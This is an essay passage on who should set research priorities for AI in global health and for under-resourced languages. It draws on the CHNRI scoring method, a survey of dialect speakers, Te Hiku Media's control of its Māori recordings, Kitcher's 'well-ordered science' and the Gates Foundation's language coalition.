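Health researchers have a more formal way to set priorities. Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, tells the history of the method he developed for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. Experts propose research ideas, an organising group merges duplicates, and the experts score the remaining ideas.

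Song, Jiang and colleagues used this method in *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health* (2026). They had 51 experts score 155 ideas on five criteria: feasibility, potential effect on disease burden, potential to change how people think about the problem, likelihood of practical use, and fairness.

The same five criteria appear in an earlier exercise, which Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024), in *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, describe in more detail. For each idea and criterion, an expert answered 1 (likely to meet it) or 0 (unlikely). Experts who knew the subject but were unsure could answer 0.5, and those who didn't know enough left the answer blank. The scores follow from simple averages:

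criterion score = sum of the answers ÷ number of experts who answered

priority score = average of the five criterion scores

Suppose 36 of 51 experts answer 1 on feasibility, nine answer 0, two answer 0.5 and four leave it blank. The feasibility score is 37 ÷ 47, or 79 percent. If the other four criteria score 70, 60, 65 and 86 percent, the idea's priority score is 72 percent.

In the AI exercise, the highest-ranked ideas were for dealing with epidemics, such as using AI to predict outbreaks and improve the diagnosis of infectious diseases. Mobile health services adapted to local culture, the kind PROMPTS and MATRI provide, also ranked highly. Experts from low- and middle-income countries prioritised infectious disease control and fair access to diagnosis, while those from high-income countries put more emphasis on infrastructure and analysing the effects of climate.

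An overall ranking therefore depends on who is on the panel. For example, experts from poorer countries might give a test for infections 90 percent and a climate model 60 percent, while experts from richer countries do the reverse. With 34 experts from poorer countries and 17 from richer ones, the test would average 80 percent and the climate model 70 percent. If the group sizes were swapped, the climate model would lead by the same margin, even if each group's scores stayed the same.

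As with the counts of papers, the difference between the two groups probably reflects need more than culture. It still matters, because a panel drawn mostly from rich countries could produce a sensible-looking agenda that ranks other people's most urgent problems in the middle.

Rudan reports that rankings become stable with 45 to 55 scorers. More experts of the same kind would therefore produce much the same list, but patients might still disagree with it. Experts usually volunteer for these exercises. For the one on pandemics, the organisers emailed nearly 1,000 members and affiliates of a professional society, and 42 members scored the ideas. The method does let patients or the public change the weight of each criterion.

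A high rank also doesn't guarantee funding. In 2009 the World Health Organization showed funders the top ideas from five exercises on child deaths. Sixteen funders' representatives ranked the ideas and divided an imaginary $100 among them, and their preferences often differed from the researchers'. Rudan concludes that funders should take part from the beginning. This would make the results more likely to matter, but it would also give funders a say in what counts as a priority.

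### What speakers want from language technology

Developers who add a language often start with the tools that English already has. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages about which tools they would find useful. The table shows the share in favour of each.

| Tool | In favour (%) |
|---|---|
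| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71 |
| Transcription of spoken dialect into Standard German | 61 |
| Transcription of spoken dialect into written dialect | 58 |
| Translation from dialect into Standard German | 52 |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52 |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48 |
| Program that reads dialect text aloud | 47 |
| Search engine that understands dialect | 43 |
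| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34 |
| Spellchecker for dialect | 25 |
| Translation from dialect into a foreign language | 25 |

People mostly wanted computers to understand their dialect and were less keen for computers to produce it. They also tended to prefer tools for speech to tools for text. Fifty-nine percent opposed spellcheckers. Some said that they spell words the way people in their area pronounce them, and that a spellchecker would replace their spelling with somebody else's. Translation programs, search engines and spellcheckers are the most widely used language tools in the European Union, but all three were fairly unpopular in this survey, so a developer who looked only at what people use in standard languages would have started with the wrong tools.

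Speakers of Low German, a declining regional language with several proposed spelling systems, were more favourable to spellcheckers than other respondents from Germany and Austria. Swiss respondents were less favourable, but 87 percent wanted an assistant that understands their dialect. Even "German dialects" is therefore too broad a category for choosing a product.

Blaschke and colleagues recruited people through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, so enthusiasts are overrepresented. But removing the 115 language activists hardly changed the order of preferences. A bigger obstacle to applying the results elsewhere is that dialect speakers in these countries usually also speak Standard German and can type a search in it, whereas someone in Malawi who speaks only Chichewa can't switch to English.

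Speech also came first when Lent and colleagues, cited by Blaschke and colleagues, surveyed 37 speakers of creoles, languages that grew out of contact between other languages. The case for starting with speech is stronger where many people can't read, because even perfect text in a local language is of little use to someone who speaks the language but doesn't read it. In *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen*, González Senosiain (2026) reports from a September summit in Accra, where one speaker said that language technology in Ghana "is not a text problem. It is a voice problem."

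The speaker's project had 16 hours of recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech-recognition system, on about 680,000 hours, though these covered many languages. The speaker's project releases its recordings openly so that other teams don't have to start from nothing. According to ABC News, Google is funding a much larger effort, Project Vaani, to record speech in every district of India and collect more than 150,000 hours in total.

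Other teams at the summit designed their tools to work offline, including one that helps sellers of cocoa waste find buyers. Judges asked whether each tool would fit into people's existing habits. These views come from people who build and judge technology, not from a survey of the farmers. They still point to two design choices, speech and offline use, that a benchmark of translated text questions would not test.

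### Does every language need what English has?

In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, the linguist Steven Bird (2022) objects to the label "low-resource" itself. He argues that it ranks all languages by how much data they have, with English and a few others at the top. Languages lower down then seem deficient, and the remedy seems to be more data, until they have the same tools as English. Anyone who accepts the label has therefore already assumed what speakers need.

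Bird replies that people use different languages for different purposes. At least half the world's people speak more than one language, and many use one for school and business and another at home. He distinguishes standardised languages, such as English, from contact languages, which connect people of different regions, and from local languages, which have few speakers and are mainly spoken. The lack of a written literature doesn't make a local language a failed version of English, since its speakers may already read and write in another language.

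The label "low-resource" also groups together languages with little in common, and if "low" means less than English, it covers every other language. Bird quotes another researcher, Kuhn, complaining that people apply it both to Tamil, with 75 million speakers and thousands of years of written texts, and to Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few written texts. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) makes a similar point about African languages, which researchers often assume are all in the same position.

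Bird uses a tsunami warning to show what difference this makes. Technologists might try to translate the warning automatically into every local language. Bird would send it in a standardised language, which some people in each area understand, and rely on them to pass it on in the contact language and then in local ones. These people could also correct bad advice. Telling villagers on the Indonesian island of Flores to run to higher ground, for example, could send them into the path of landslides.

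This works for a public warning, because one bilingual neighbour can tell a whole village, but less well for private questions. A woman who is bleeding at night, or whose husband is the only bilingual person in the house, may need a service that understands her directly.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) compares the usual framing of these languages to the race in which Achilles never catches the tortoise, because it has moved on by the time he reaches where it was. If the goal is to match whatever English has now, other languages will always be behind. The comparison is more persuasive as a criticism of that goal than as a forecast. The best models' exam scores in Chichewa have come close to their scores in English, but even if a language caught up with English, its speakers could still lack the tools they want.

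But many speakers of smaller languages do want mainstream tools. Blaschke and colleagues cite surveys of speakers of Karelian, Breton, Basque and Sardinian in which more people considered spellcheckers and machine translation desirable than not. Surveys of Mauritian Creole and Alsatian speakers had similar results. Researchers who decided for these speakers that their languages don't need a spellchecker would be making the mistake Bird criticises in others.

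The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Bird supports developing the usual tools for languages with a realistic prospect of standardisation, such as Irish and Zulu, and would reserve the term "under-resourced" for those. Chichewa, which millions of people speak and many write, seems to belong with them. His argument against the usual tools applies mainly to the smallest, mostly oral languages, and it is a reason to ask their speakers first. He tried this in a remote community in northern Australia. In *Centering the Speech Community*, Bird and Yibarbuk describe five years of work there, in which they built simple tools to support their collaboration. The experience made Bird question his view of language as data for machines. Few companies, though, would spend five years on one community.

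### Te Hiku Media and the Māori recordings

Speakers who want speech technology may still want to control it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to the iwi (tribes) of New Zealand's far north, wanted software to transcribe its decades of recordings of native speakers. In 2018 it held a competition in which people read Māori sentences aloud, and it collected more than 300 hours of speech in about ten days. Its engineers used these readings to train their own speech recogniser.

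Companies offered to buy the data, and Te Hiku refused. It considers itself the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence lets others use them only for purposes that benefit Māori. New Zealand's schools once punished children for speaking Māori, and Te Hiku's leaders did not want foreign companies to sell the language back to the descendants of those children.

Te Hiku therefore chose the problem, held the data and built the system. The problem came from its own archive, and a company looking for the largest market would have had little reason to begin there. People's trust in the broadcaster probably also helped it collect so much speech so quickly. Georgia Tech describes a similar aim in health research, with locally led work as an alternative to "helicopter science", in which Western researchers collect data and leave.

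Controlling who can use recordings has drawbacks. The Ghanaian project in Accra gives its recordings away to save the next team time, while developers need Te Hiku's permission to use its recordings. If other companies' assistants are worse at Māori as a result, some Māori speakers may disagree with Te Hiku's decision to restrict access. A licence also can't protect speech that is already on the public web. OpenAI's figures for Whisper's training data include more than a thousand hours labelled as Māori.

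### Well-ordered science

Te Hiku could decide for itself because it had its own archive, engineers and audience. Most decisions about AI research affect people who have none of these, and many people distrust those who now make them. Anthropic reports that in the YouGov survey, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts.

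In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed "well-ordered science" as a standard for such decisions. He imagines a group that represents the different points of view in a society. Its members start with their own wishes, then revise them after learning from scientists what research might achieve and from one another how various problems affect people's lives. Together they decide which results would be worth having and how much each matters. Experts estimate how likely each line of research is to produce those results. The group then divides the budget, within moral limits on how scientists may do research, and votes if it can't agree.

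Kitcher doesn't expect anyone to hold this meeting for every grant. Science is well ordered if its agenda matches what such a group would have chosen, however the agenda came about. He rejects a simple vote on research because people may not know what is possible or what others need. In later work he extended the group to represent all of humanity.

None of the surveys comes close to this. Claude's interviewees described their wishes but learned nothing from one another. The health experts estimated what research could achieve, but they didn't have to listen to patients before scoring. The dialect speakers got a short definition of each tool but had no chance to try any of them.

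Two hypothetical projects show what the standard would require. One is a tool that helps nurses in rural clinics recognise newborns in danger. The other is speech recognition for a language that 5,000 people speak and few write.

Kitcher's group would probably give the newborns high priority, since many die and little AI research has addressed these deaths. But after hearing from nurses, it might decide that the clinics need oxygen and more staff before they need software. This is an advantage of the method, because a group that can choose only among AI projects can't reach that conclusion.

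The language with 5,000 speakers is a harder case, because a group that represents all of humanity might reasonably spend the money on a language with 50 million. The group might also learn that the 5,000 would rather have help recording their elders' stories. Deliberation could then prevent a project the speakers don't want, but the group still might not fund the recordings.

### Researchers, buyers and donors

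The chemist Michael Polanyi made the classic case for letting researchers choose their own problems in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people working on a huge jigsaw puzzle. Each watches what the others have done and adds the piece they are best placed to find, and a central authority directing them would only slow them down. Nobody can predict which discoveries will turn out to be useful, as Penda Health's use of a general-purpose model illustrates.

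Letting researchers choose their own problems has worked less well for newborns, because rural clinics keep few of the digital records that attract AI researchers. For a small language, the likely result is a clever paper rather than a useful tool. Bird quotes a linguist who recalls a speech researcher asking for his recordings. The researcher wanted to work out a language's sounds and words automatically from recordings and translations alone, which was much more interesting to a computer scientist than building a good speech recogniser.

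Researchers are also less free than Polanyi's picture suggests. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that deciding which tasks belong in a benchmark is partly an ethical decision about which tasks matter. An influential benchmark steers the research of people who had no part in choosing it. The paper compares benchmarks with intelligence tests. Binet and Simon designed the first such test in 1905 to identify schoolchildren with learning difficulties, and that purpose influenced what the test counted as intelligence.

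Supporters of markets would leave the choice to buyers. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can gather everything that millions of people know about their own circumstances, but that prices let people act on that knowledge. A company loses money if it builds a tool nobody wants, whereas researchers can still publish a paper about one. Markets can also serve poor people when the price is low enough. Penda's model cost only a few cents per patient, so a general model might help with newborns even where nobody could afford a specialised one. But a company would have much less reason to pay for a large trial of whether the model saved newborns' lives.

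A language spoken by 5,000 poor people has almost no chance in the market. If each of them paid $2 a year, a company would earn $10,000, which wouldn't pay an engineer for long. A language spoken by 10 million equally poor people could bring in $20 million.

Philanthropy can fund work that neither buyers nor governments will pay for. The political scientist Rob Reich, in *Just Giving* (2018), observes that foundations answer to neither customers nor voters. He considers this a problem for democracy, but also an opportunity, because a foundation can take risks on experiments that may need decades to succeed. Saving newborns is a good cause for a foundation because it is valuable and the parents often can't pay. With many donors, one might also choose to help a small language. But its speakers would depend on that donor staying interested, and they couldn't vote the donor out.

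The newborns have a reasonable chance under deliberation or philanthropy. The small language does badly under all four approaches, because each tends to favour larger numbers of people, citations, dollars or lives improved. Its speakers would do better with a modest budget of their own and the right to refuse projects, which is roughly the position Te Hiku created for itself. This wouldn't work for the newborns, because no single community can pay for the research or benefit from it alone.

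### A coalition of 60 partners

The Gates Foundation's language coalition, announced on September 21, 2026, is a current example of how an agenda forms. ABC News reports that its 60 partners include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, along with other companies, philanthropies and organisations that already work on languages. They aim to reach more than 3 billion people over five years by better coordinating their existing efforts.

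The foundation led the effort to set this goal. It convened the partners a week after committing $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farmers, and it believes that AI in more languages could reduce global inequality. Some partners had their own reasons to agree. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on socially beneficial uses of AI, acknowledged that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". Better language data would help poor patients and also improve the companies' products. The news story mentions no survey or vote among the 3 billion people, although some of the partners may know well what those people want.

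The coalition set its goal as a number of people, so it chose to count speakers equally rather than languages. Our imaginary language with 5,000 speakers would contribute one part in 600,000 of the target, so a partner who wanted to meet the target efficiently would leave it until last. A goal of reaching 1,000 languages would count each language equally, but it might leave hundreds of millions of people waiting.

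The story also leaves out who will hold the data. If the partners publish their recordings, a start-up in Lilongwe can use them for free, but so can companies that the speakers would have refused. If each company keeps what it collects, the start-up may have to buy access to recordings of its own language. A third option is Mozilla Data Collective, where communities upload data on their own terms.

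Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said details such as the coalition's governance were still under discussion. A secretariat will track what each partner has promised, and the foundation may "nudge" partners to fill the larger gaps. The foundation has $1 billion to spend on AI, so a nudge can be persuasive, but the story describes no penalty for breaking a promise and no way for speakers to object to a project. It also doesn't define "reach", so a woman in Malawi might count as reached when her phone has a menu in Chichewa, or only when a service can correctly interpret her message that her water has broken.
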